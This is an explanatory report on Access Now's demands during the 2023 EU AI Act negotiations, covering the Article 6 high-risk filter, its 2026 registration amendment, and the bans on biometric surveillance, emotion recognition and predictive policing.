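# Access Now's demands during the 2023 trilogues on the EU AI Act

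## The AI Act, the trilogue and what Access Now asked for in mid-2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU institutions negotiated its final text behind closed doors between June and December 2023. Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, campaigned throughout those talks, both in its own name and as part of a changing group of organisations (the coalition) that included European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch. Access Now wanted a full ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces and further bans on AI in policing and migration control. It also wanted negotiators to delete a rule that lets a developer decide that the law's main duties do not apply to its system. Its spokespeople on the Act were Daniel Leufer,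 a senior policy analyst, and Caterina Rodelli, an EU policy analyst who concentrated on migration.

### The tiers of the Act

The Act regulates AI according to the risk of each use. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a summary by the Parliament's research service, describes four levels in the Commission's proposal. The Act bans the top level, which covers practices that the Commission considered contrary to EU values, such as social scoring by governments. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the second level, only under duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, and only after a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. The third level carries light duties, mainly on transparency, and all other AI carries no new duties.

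A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit, welfare, policing and migration. The Commission's proposal made every system with an Annex III purpose automatically high-risk. The Council and the Parliament each added a further test, the Article 6 filter, which lets a provider (the company that develops the system) conclude that its system is not high-risk. The Act distinguishes providers from deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as a police force or an employer. Earlier drafts called deployers "users".

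Most of Access Now's demands concerned where to draw the lines between these tiers. A high-risk practice, one tier below a ban, is lawful for anyone who meets the duties, so high-risk status was the natural fallback for a negotiator who would not accept a ban.

### How the trilogue worked

Both the directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must approve an EU law of this kind. Each first adopts its own version of the text, called its mandate. They then negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

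The Council adopted its mandate unanimously on 6 December 2022. Ambassadors had sent ministers the text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The text excluded national security, defence and military purposes from the Act and gave police more freedom to use high-risk systems. The Parliament adopted its mandate on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It considerably lengthened the list of bans and added a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which deployers of high-risk systems would have to carry out before using them.

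The negotiators worked from a very long table, much of which is reproduced in a note of 24 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Its columns hold, in order, the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement. Officials went through the rows in technical meetings, marking them green once the wording was settled and red if they had to wait for a political decision. They held ten such meetings between 18 July and 25 September alone, according to a second note, from the Council's Presidency, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023).

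Spain held the Council Presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for all the governments. It could not depart from the Council's mandate on its own, so when it wanted room to compromise, it asked the governments' ambassadors, who meet as the Permanent Representatives Committee, for a revised mandate. It obtained revised mandates in July, September and October. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work for the Parliament.

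The November note also gives the official dates. The first political trilogue followed immediately after the Parliament's vote on 14 June, and the institutions used it to set out their priorities and tell their officials to start work on the whole text. On 18 July the negotiators agreed on some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on support for innovation. The Presidency hoped to settle the Article 6 filter, the Annex III list and the scope of the Act at the third trilogue, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, but the talks failed on all three. The negotiators agreed on the filter at the fourth, in Brussels on 24 October. CDT (2023), written before the autumn, gave 26 October as the planned date. The bans, the exceptions for police and national security, and the rules for general-purpose AI remained open for the fifth.

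Agence Europe reported that the last meeting began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December, five days after the governments had approved another revised mandate. It was still going on Friday 8 December, when 70 civil society groups and 34 experts sent the negotiators a letter, Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), urging them not to trade rights away. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Agreed* (2023) puts the end of the talks late that Friday. Other accounts, such as Radel-Cormann's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (2024), give 9 December. The European Parliament adopted the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its procedure file, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

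Outsiders could not attend any of these meetings and had no regular access to the drafts. The Council's notes were marked "LIMITE", which restricts their circulation. The coalition relied partly on leaked documents and press reports when it reviewed the talks in Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*. Organisations could still publish demands when the negotiators were about to decide. Access Now issued an open letter to the Parliament two days before the October trilogue in Brussels, and one to the Council eight days before the final round.

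### The votes of May and June 2023

Access Now had set its priorities before the trilogue opened. On 11 May, the Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees approved the draft that the full Parliament would vote on in June. Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* welcomed most of the draft, and Leufer called the Parliament "brave and bold".

Access Now put the bans first among the gains. The draft banned live remote biometric identification (RBI), the identification of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily data, in public spaces, and most use of RBI on recordings. It also banned predictive policing, discriminatory biometric categorisation, the mass scraping of biometric data to build surveillance databases, and emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. Access Now also approved of the fundamental rights impact assessment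 (FRIA), which public authorities would have to publish, and of a wider public EU database of high-risk systems, which would now show where public authorities used them. It noted some progress on migration, as the draft brought the EU's large migration databases within the Act and added border surveillance and predictive analytics to the high-risk list.

It then asked the trilogue negotiators to remove the Article 6 filter, which it thought threatened to turn the Act into self-regulation. It also asked them to ban automated risk assessment in migration procedures and predictive systems used to curtail migration, and to shorten the grace period that the draft gave the operators of the migration databases. Finally, it asked them to reject any attempt to exclude national security, law enforcement or migration authorities from the law's scope.

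Rodelli called the June plenary the Parliament's last chance to add the migration bans. The plenary kept the committees' protections but did not add the bans. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), released on 14 June, repeated the lists of gains and priorities almost unchanged, but its full title now included the point that the ban on dangerous surveillance did not extend to migrant people at the borders. Rodelli accused the Parliament of drawing "a thick line between the haves and the have nots". Leufer said the negotiating team had a strong mandate and should "hold the line against industry lobbying and state overreach".

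Access Now wanted the negotiators to defend the Parliament's newly passed text on scope, but to reverse it or go further on the filter and migration.

### The July statement

The fullest version of the demands came a month later. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights* (2023) reports that 150 organisations published a joint statement, "The AI Act must protect people's rights", on 12 July 2023. Access Now was one of thirteen organisations that drafted it. Statewatch's *EU*, a news item that reprints the statement, lists 150 numbered signatories, although a few organisations appear twice. The signatories ranged from Human Rights Watch and Transparency International to small migrant-support groups.

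Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* lists eighteen demands under three headings. The first heading covers people affected by AI systems. It calls for all deployers of high-risk systems, public and private, to carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before each deployment, involving civil society and the people concerned. Deployers should also register their use of these systems in the EU database, and public bodies should register every AI system they use, whatever its risk tier. People should be told when an AI-assisted decision affects them and be able to seek information about it, complain to a national authority and obtain a remedy. Public interest organisations should be able to bring complaints without an individual victim. Two further demands are accessibility requirements for all AI systems and the same rules for EU providers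 whose systems affect people outside the EU.

Under the second heading, on surveillance by police, security and migration authorities, the signatories asked for more than the Parliament had voted for. They wanted a ban on both live and retrospective RBI in public spaces "by all actors, without exception", whereas the Parliament had allowed some searches of recordings. They wanted the ban on predictive policing to cover systems that target places as well as people, and the ban on emotion recognition to apply in all settings. They repeated Access Now's call for migration bans. They also opposed the Council's exemption for national security and its exceptions for police and border authorities, including any exception from the duty to register.

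The third heading is about lobbying by large technology companies. Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023) discussed it alongside a 2021 estimate by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that technology firms spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU. The signatories made two demands under this heading. They wanted clear obligations on providers of general-purpose AI, so that smaller firms building on their systems would not carry the burden, and they wanted to remove the Article 6 filter and return to the Commission's classification. They argued that providers able to decide their own risk class have a reason to choose the lower one, and that authorities would struggle to enforce the Act uniformly.

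### Which mandate contained which demand

The Council's notes set the mandates side by side, and the main demands can be sorted accordingly.

| Demand | Mandate containing it | How far the mandates went |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI | Both | The Council left the details to a later act; the Parliament wrote duties for foundation models into the text |
| Registration of public authorities' high-risk systems | Both | The Council excepted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities |
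| No exemption for national security | Parliament | The Parliament exempted only military AI |
| FRIA before use | Parliament | Nearly all deployers, but a duty to publish only for some |
| Ban on live and retrospective RBI | Parliament, for the most part | A court could authorise searches of recordings after a serious crime; the Council banned only live use by police, with exceptions |
| Ban on predictive policing | Parliament, in part | Forecasts based on profiling or personal traits |
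| Ban on biometric categorisation | Parliament, in part | Sorting by sensitive or protected traits |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Parliament, in part | Policing, borders, workplaces and education |
| Same rules for systems that EU firms supply abroad | Parliament, in part | Banned systems only |
| Bans on risk assessment and predictive systems in migration | Neither | The Parliament classed predictive analytics as high-risk |
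| Removal of the Article 6 filter | Neither | Each mandate had a filter of its own |

None of these demands appeared only in the Council's mandate. The table omits complaints, which the Council did address. Its text let anyone with reason to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

The two demands in the last rows were among Access Now's three priorities, and their absence from both mandates probably made them harder to win. This is an inference from how a trilogue works, not a documented account of the talks. When one side has adopted a demand, its negotiators can refuse to close the deal without it. The Council's mandate did not require a FRIA, for example, yet in November the Presidency told the governments that some form of it was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement with the Parliament, and proposed a lighter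 version. No negotiators had instructions to insist on migration bans, so the Council had no reason to drop its opposition to them. By the time of its review in the autumn, the coalition was describing high-risk status for predictive and border surveillance systems as the least it would accept.

The filter posed a different difficulty, because both co-legislators wanted one and were bargaining over its wording. The Presidency's September compromise combined elements of their two versions. Deleting the filter had a basis in the first column of the table, since the Commission had proposed none. But the Commission has no vote on the final text, and Parliament and the Council, which do, had already moved away from its proposal. A trilogue can still produce rules that neither mandate contained, and the draft agreement on the filter included one, under which a listed system that profiles people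 always counts as high-risk. That clause narrowed the filter but left the provider's self-assessment in place.

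## The Article 6 filter on high-risk systems, from summer 2023 to the 2026 amendment

In October 2023 the negotiators narrowed the Article 6 filter instead of deleting it, and required any provider that used it to register the exempted system in the EU database. Two years later the Commission proposed to abolish that registration duty. Access Now had never wanted the filter, but it defended the duty as a safeguard on the filter's use.

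### Four versions of the rule

Much depended on the wording. For example, an employer might buy one program that ranks job applicants and another that only checks whether they have filled in every part of the form. Both would serve recruitment, an Annex III use.

Under the Commission's proposal, which had no filter, both tools were high-risk. The form checker's provider could at most have argued that checking forms was not part of recruitment.

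The Council's mandate exempted a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the action or decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The Commission would have had a year from the Act's entry into force to define "purely accessory" in binding rules, according to the four-column table in the Council of the European Union's note of 25 September 2023. The Council's Article 6 did not require providers to tell anyone they were relying on the exemption.

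Under the Parliament's mandate, a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that believed its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority and give its reasons. If customers in several countries would use the system, the notification would go to a new EU-level AI Office instead. The authority would then have three months to object. The provider could start selling in the meantime, but would risk a fine if it had misclassified the system. National authorities would also report each year on the number of notifications they received and their decisions.

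The final Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
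- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that matters to an Annex III use.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

| Version | Ranking tool | Form checker | Duties of a provider claiming the exemption |
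|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | High-risk | High-risk | No exemption available |
| Council, 2022 | High-risk, but open to argument | Exempt | None in Article 6 |
| Parliament, 2023 | High-risk if the risk is significant | Exempt | Notify an authority, which has three months to object |
| Final Act | High-risk, because it profiles | Exempt | Document the assessment and register the system |

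The form checker leaves the high-risk tier under all three filters. Under the Council's wording, the ranking tool's provider could have claimed that the ranking is only an aid to a recruiter who reads every application. The Parliament's wording left room for a similar claim, but an official would have seen it. The final Act rules out the argument for this tool, because systems that profile people stay high-risk and it is hard to rank applicants without profiling them. But for systems that do not profile anyone, the final Act is looser than the Parliament's mandate, because no authority has to review the provider's reasoning before or soon after the system goes on sale.

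### The September statement and the case for an exemption

The campaign against the filter peaked on 7 September 2023 with a joint statement. BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) lists the signatories as BEUC (the European consumer organisation), EDRi, Access Now and 115 other groups. Their only demand, repeated from the July statement, was to restore the Commission's version of Article 6.

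Access Now's *Joint statement* blamed the filter on lobbying by large technology companies and others in industry. Its main objection was that the company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. The signatories predicted that nobody would know for certain which systems were high-risk, and that member states would interpret the term differently and so fragment the single market. They also predicted that national authorities would lack the resources to monitor providers' self-assessments, and that unscrupulous developers would avoid the rules and gain an advantage over responsible ones.

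The predictions depend on one another. A vague test matters less if a well-staffed authority checks how providers apply it, and a provider has little to gain from dishonesty if it expects to be caught.

The form checker illustrates the case for some kind of exemption. Annex III lists uses, and a use such as recruitment covers trivial tools as well as powerful ones. Without a filter, the form checker's provider would have to meet every high-risk duty for a product that can do little damage. The Commission could not easily have corrected the list later, because its own draft of Article 7 let it add uses to Annex III but not remove them. The Council Presidency defended its compromise on similar grounds, saying that listed systems would be high-risk by default and that the exemption would cover those that "exceptionally" posed no significant risk.

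Industry made a broader complaint. Trade associations for developers and users of AI supported risk-based regulation in DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), but warned that some proposed measures would disproportionately burden European businesses and consumers. After the law passed, the technology industry association CCIA promoted a study by Martin Ebers, which found that the high-risk classification lacked adequate empirical support. Like Access Now, Ebers expected legal uncertainty, but he was worried about overregulation.

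The September statement does not answer the argument about harmless tools. Its signatories wanted a process that was "objective, coherent and legally certain", and the Commission's text came close to that by treating the form checker and the ranking tool alike. But the argument about harmless tools supports only having an exemption, not letting providers grant it to themselves. The Parliament's mandate had at least given an authority the chance to object.

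### October 2023

By late September the Presidency had drafted a compromise. The provider would assess its own system against three criteria, record the assessment and enter the system in a database. Market surveillance authorities could make random checks and order corrections. The Presidency also offered to drop an exemption the Council had wanted for micro and small companies selling tools for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It reasoned that the harm to people would not depend on the company's size.

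The Parliament and the Presidency still differed on one point, on which the Parliament was further from Access Now's position. According to the September note, the Parliament wanted to change the three criteria to give providers more freedom to classify their own systems. The governments gave the Presidency a revised mandate on 29 September. After the talks in Strasbourg failed, the Presidency planned to take the same mandate to the trilogue of 24 October, as the Council of the European Union recorded in a note of 17 October.

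Between the two meetings, on 13 October, the Parliament's Legal Service produced a paper on the filter. Access Now called it a negative opinion. Schmalenberger (2023) requested the document under the EU's access rules in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*. The Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, but identified an informal "non-paper" on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, which it then placed on its public register. The Parliament had registered the request only on 26 October, so the public gained access to the paper after the negotiators had agreed.

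Access Now therefore overstated the paper's status, since a non-paper does not commit the institution, but it seems to have been right about the paper's direction. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reports that the legal office criticised the exemptions and expressed reservations, but does not give the legal reasoning.

The Parliament's lead negotiators kept the filter regardless. Their revised text, as described by Digital Watch, exempted systems that had minimal influence on a decision, enhanced human work, detected patterns in decisions or did preparatory tasks. Profiling systems stayed high-risk. Market surveillance authorities could review a provider's classification and fine the provider for misclassifying a system, and the Commission could adjust the criteria in certain circumstances. Most of this survived into the final Act.

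The agreement on 24 October followed the same lines. Written two days later, the law firm Morgan Lewis' report *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) gives a smart grammar checker as an example of a tool that only improves the quality of work. It describes the four conditions as if a system had to meet all of them. The final Act requires only one, so the exemption is much wider than the report suggested.

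Morgan Lewis also asked how anyone would establish that a system qualified, and what standard of proof would apply. Article 6(4), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system under Article 49(2), and show the documentation to national authorities on request. The Act sets no standard of proof for the assessment. The Commission may later add to the four conditions or delete some of them if it has concrete and reliable evidence that the change is justified.

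In its review of the talks, published by Amnesty International, the coalition acknowledged that negotiators had tried to narrow the loophole and that exemptions would have to appear in the public database. It still expected developers to have significant scope to argue that their systems were not high-risk.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also supported the objection in an open letter to the three institutions on 8 November (Türk, 2023, *UNITED NATIONS*). He warned that self-assessment would create considerable legal uncertainty and undercut enforcement and accountability, which closely matched the September statement. He also wanted the classification to depend on a system's actual or foreseeable effects on human rights, and not only on technical or safety criteria. The final test does refer to fundamental rights. But the negotiators had agreed on the filter two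 weeks before the letter, and they did not reopen it.

### Registration and the AI Omnibus

Registration under Article 49(2) is the only routine way for outsiders to learn that a provider has used the filter. Anyone can consult the entries except those for police, migration and border systems, which go into a closed section. Authorities can use the register to choose which systems to check.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delete this duty as part of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that it presented as simplification. The provider would still have had to document its assessment and produce it on request, but an authority has to know about a system before it can request it.

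In February 2026, Access Now organised a response, *A call to EU legislators*, signed by 52 organisations and eight individuals. Most of the organisations were campaign groups, but Norway's equality ombud, a public body, also signed. The response named three consequences of deletion. Authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, so they could not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. Providers could leave the high-risk tier unseen and undercut competitors that complied. People affected by a system would lack the information to challenge its exemption.

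A Commission staff document estimated that registering would take no more than 2.5 hours on average, because the provider already had the information, and would cost €100 per company. The signatories called this saving severely disproportionate to the damage. The estimate weakens the Commission's case, since a duty that costs so little is hardly a serious burden on business. The better argument for lighter registration is the principle that the provider of a system posing no significant risk should not face much the same paperwork as the provider of a high-risk one.

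The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that kept registration but required less information. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) said one of the Commission's worst proposals had been stopped, but urged both institutions to reject the whole package because of its delays and weaker transparency. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

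The official text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July and records the Council's decision on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, but the Official Journal contradicts this.

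In the recitals, EU legislators called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and said they wanted to make it more proportionate. To do so, they deleted two items from the information providers must submit: a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and the list of member states where the system was available.

The coalition saved the duty to register, but the two deletions remove information that matters for Access Now's argument. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, such as "narrow procedural task", but the public will no longer see why it thinks the condition applies. The register will also be less useful for comparing countries. Researchers can still count exemptions by the provider's address, but that shows where companies are based, not where people encounter their systems.

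### The four predictions in December 2026

The Omnibus also delayed any test of the September statement, because it moved the start date of the rules for Annex III systems, including Article 6(3) itself, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems in products under EU safety law now start on 2 August 2028. The legislators justified the delay by saying that both the technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise the Act were late. EPRS reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026.

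So far, there is some evidence on only one of the predictions, that of legal uncertainty. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reports that the Commission published a draft on 19 May, more than three months late, and described its list of examples as non-exhaustive. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, according to CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines* (2026).

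Neither side found the draft clear enough. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group that had signed the February letter, told the Commission that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. MLex reports that business groups also complained of remaining uncertainty, but feared that the guidelines would classify more systems as high-risk. These complaints only partly support the prediction, because some of the doubt concerns the boundaries of the Annex III uses themselves, and providers would have faced that doubt under the Commission's original text too.

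It is too early to tell whether the market will fragment, because no provider has yet had to apply the filter. Finding out would require comparing how often providers in different countries use it and how authorities respond. The annual reports in the Parliament's mandate would have supplied much of this information, more than the slimmer register will.

Enforcement is also untested, although the early signs are not encouraging. The final Act lets authorities evaluate a system that they suspect its provider has misclassified, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. It is unclear whether they have the staff to use these powers, and the September statement was about resources. The delay in setting up national supervision, which the legislators acknowledged, suggests that the concern was reasonable, but it does not show how authorities will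 perform once the duties apply.

It is also too early to tell whether unscrupulous developers will gain the predicted advantage. They have an incentive to claim the exemption falsely, since a provider that claims it avoids a conformity assessment and the obligations that come with it, and only has to produce a document and a database entry. The strength of that incentive will depend on how likely a false claim is to be discovered.

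Until then, providers have a simpler way than the filter to avoid the high-risk duties. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that puts its ranking tool on the market in November 2027 and doesn't change the design can keep supplying it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements or claiming any exemption.

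## The bans on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing

After negotiators agreed on the Article 6 filter in October 2023, the bans were the main unresolved part of Access Now's programme. The final Act partly bans four of the five practices the coalition wanted to outlaw and allows the fifth, identifying people from recordings, under conditions. The last column of the table is based on Articles 5 and 26(10) of the Act.

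| Practice | Coalition's demand | Parliament's mandate | Council's position | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI | Ban in public spaces, for all users | The same | Ban for police only, with exceptions | Ban for police only, with three exceptions |
| Post RBI | Ban in public spaces, for all users | Ban, except for court-approved searches after a serious crime | High-risk | High-risk, with authorisation for some police searches |
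| Emotion recognition | Ban in all settings | Ban in policing, borders, workplaces and education | No ban at first; later open to one in workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban | Ban on sorting by sensitive or protected traits | No ban at first; later some flexibility | Ban on inferring six kinds of trait, with an exception that mentions police |
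| Predictive policing | Ban, for people and places | Ban on forecasts based on profiling or personal traits | High-risk | Ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality |

### What Articles 5 and 26(10) allow

Article 5 restricts real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) only when it is used for law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers' faces has to comply with data protection law, but not with this ban. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces two of the three exceptions. One covers a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. Another lets police locate or identify a suspect if the offence is listed in Annex II of the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The third exception covers searches for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual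 exploitation. Police need approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, although in an emergency they may start without it and apply within 24 hours. They also need a national law that permits real-time RBI, because the Act gives them no power to use it.

The rules for searching recordings are looser. Under Article 26(10), police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, either from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect, such as by running a still from a robbery video through a database, if they have objective facts linked to the offence. The article forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a missing person. It doesn't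 require the offence to be serious, whereas the Parliament had wanted to limit searches to serious crimes that had already taken place.

The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. Its last clause in *Article 5* excludes the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". This could be read as exempting police altogether, or as letting them sort only images they already hold lawfully. In Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition wrongly said that this ban applied in workplaces and education, which is the limit on the emotion recognition ban.

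The ban on predictive policing stops police from using a system that predicts whether someone will offend based solely on a profile or personality traits. They may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places also remain lawful. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, the criminal justice group Fair Trials criticised the exemption for these forecasts when the deal was announced, because police across Europe widely use them and there is evidence that they reinforce racism in policing. Leufer wrote on 9 December 2023 that the latest leaked version of the ban was too vague to stop any existing system. The final wording is clearer, but a police force can probably avoid the ban by adding case facts to the profile.

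### The argument over exceptions

Access Now objected to both live and retrospective identification because, Leufer said, both "destroy anonymity in public spaces". The European AI & Society Fund summarised an example he gave WIRED of a person standing in a train station. Live camera feeds can identify the person on the spot, and software that searches older footage can show that the same person visited the station, a bank and a supermarket the day before.

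The example shows why banning only live use would have left much of the problem unsolved. A retrospective search can reconstruct someone's movements over days, including days when the police had no interest in them. The coalition said in its 2024 analysis that the Act "makes a big error" in assuming that the extra time reduces the harm. The example also helps explain the opposition to narrow exceptions. To find one missing person in a station, a system has to scan the faces of everyone who passes the camera, and the same equipment could later be used to search for demonstrators.

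The governments' case is strongest when time is short. A live match might find an abducted child before the kidnapper leaves the station, or stop an attack, when searching the footage later would be too late. A murder or trafficking suspect might also escape again if police learn the suspect's location only afterwards. The three exceptions address these situations, and a total ban would rule out live identification in all of them.

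But governments wanted more than these cases. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) traces what each country asked for, using minutes of the ambassadors' meetings. In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. The final list has 16 crimes, including environmental crime, though several states had wanted dozens more. Greece asked to exempt prisons and border zones from any ban.

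France defended biometric categorisation in a document of 24 November. It wanted police to be able to search for a person who expressed a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Spain's ambassador had called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement" in October, while Spain was negotiating for all the governments. Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic also opposed a complete ban. According to Maggiore and colleagues, Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries that admitted to using predictive policing algorithms.

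In a letter to the Council, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), the coalition replied that insufficient prohibitions were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" the practices. Once a law sets the conditions for live facial recognition, a government can present its own scheme as compliance with EU rules. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer interviewed by Maggiore and colleagues, said that a practice covered by an exception is not automatically allowed, since national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less reassured. She said that oversight mostly starts after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

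Ekker is right about the law, but the coalition was making a political prediction as well as a legal claim. The weak point in its position is that the signatories never addressed the abducted child in their three letters that autumn. They wrote that police AI was discriminatory and ineffective, but offered no evidence about live searches for missing people. If the claim held for those searches too, it would be a good reason to refuse every exception. Without that evidence, their demand depended on the view that the loss of anonymity for everyone else outweighs whatever such a search might achieve.

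### Three letters and the final trilogue

Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), the first of the letters, went to Benifei and Tudorache, the Parliament's lead negotiators, the day before the trilogue of 24 October. Access Now and eleven other organisations signed it. They asked the negotiators to "defend the Parliament mandate", which was less than the coalition had demanded in July, when it wanted to remove the Parliament's exception for searches of recordings. The signatories pointed out that the EU's data protection authorities had called for the same bans, and warned that two and a half years of work would be wasted if the negotiators gave up these protections.

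The coalition's review of the talks, published by Amnesty International, reported that leaked documents from the Council and the Parliament showed both were inclined to ban only police use of real-time RBI. The Council was also considering a ban on emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, which the coalition called "a bizarre limitation". Both limited bans became law.

On 29 November Access Now and fourteen other groups wrote to the governments asking for a full ban on remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Their letter cited Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, among those who wanted stricter rules. When the ambassadors met the same day, Denmark's ambassador said that any ban on emotion recognition had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. Maggiore and colleagues found in the minutes that the Netherlands,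 Portugal and Slovakia took a similar line and were generally critical of extending bans to law enforcement.

Industry was also uneasy about the ban on biometric categorisation. DOT Europe's *Joint Statement on Biometric Categorization in the EU AI Act* (2023), published by a group of trade associations on 30 November, urged policymakers not to neglect discussion of the issue for the sake of speed.

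The Spanish Presidency wanted to finish the negotiations before the European elections of 2024, which it expected to strengthen the far right, and before Hungary took over the Presidency in the second half of that year. The final trilogue opened on 6 December 2023. An official who attended told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were "exhausted" after a night of talks and reached the bans only at six in the morning.

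The coalition made its last appeal on 8 December, the final day of the talks. The individual signatories included Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Their letter, Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), accused governments of "extremist demands" to let police sort people by race, gender, sexuality, religion and political views. It said that academics had widely discredited emotion recognition tools such as AI "lie detectors", which governments wanted to keep for policing and migration, and that no deal was worth legitimising them. Negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight that day.

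### The dispute over the deal

At the press conference, Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the Act, called the rule on RBI "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who had led the talks for the Council, said there were "no loopholes" that undermined fundamental rights. Access Now disputed both statements on 14 December in *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023). It called the supposed ban a "guidebook" for using a technology that did not belong in a democratic society.

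The post's main example of a loophole was emotion recognition. Governments had got policing and migration removed from the Parliament's ban, which would leave the people least able to object with the least protection. Access Now was also worried about the exception for medical and safety purposes. It wrote that companies already sold "aggression detection" systems that labelled images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men, and that a school or employer might install one in the name of safety.

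Access Now also rejected Artigas's claim that all outstanding political issues were settled. No definitive legal text existed yet. Officials still had to write the definitions and exceptions in technical meetings, and France had said it would continue discussions.

The negotiators had a reasonable defence. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* quoted Benifei as saying that the effort had been worth it, and described the limits announced that weekend. Police would need court approval for RBI and could use it only for a defined list of crimes. Live searches would be restricted in time and place, and police could search recordings only to find people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. The official who spoke to Maggiore and colleagues also counted independent authorisation as an achievement.

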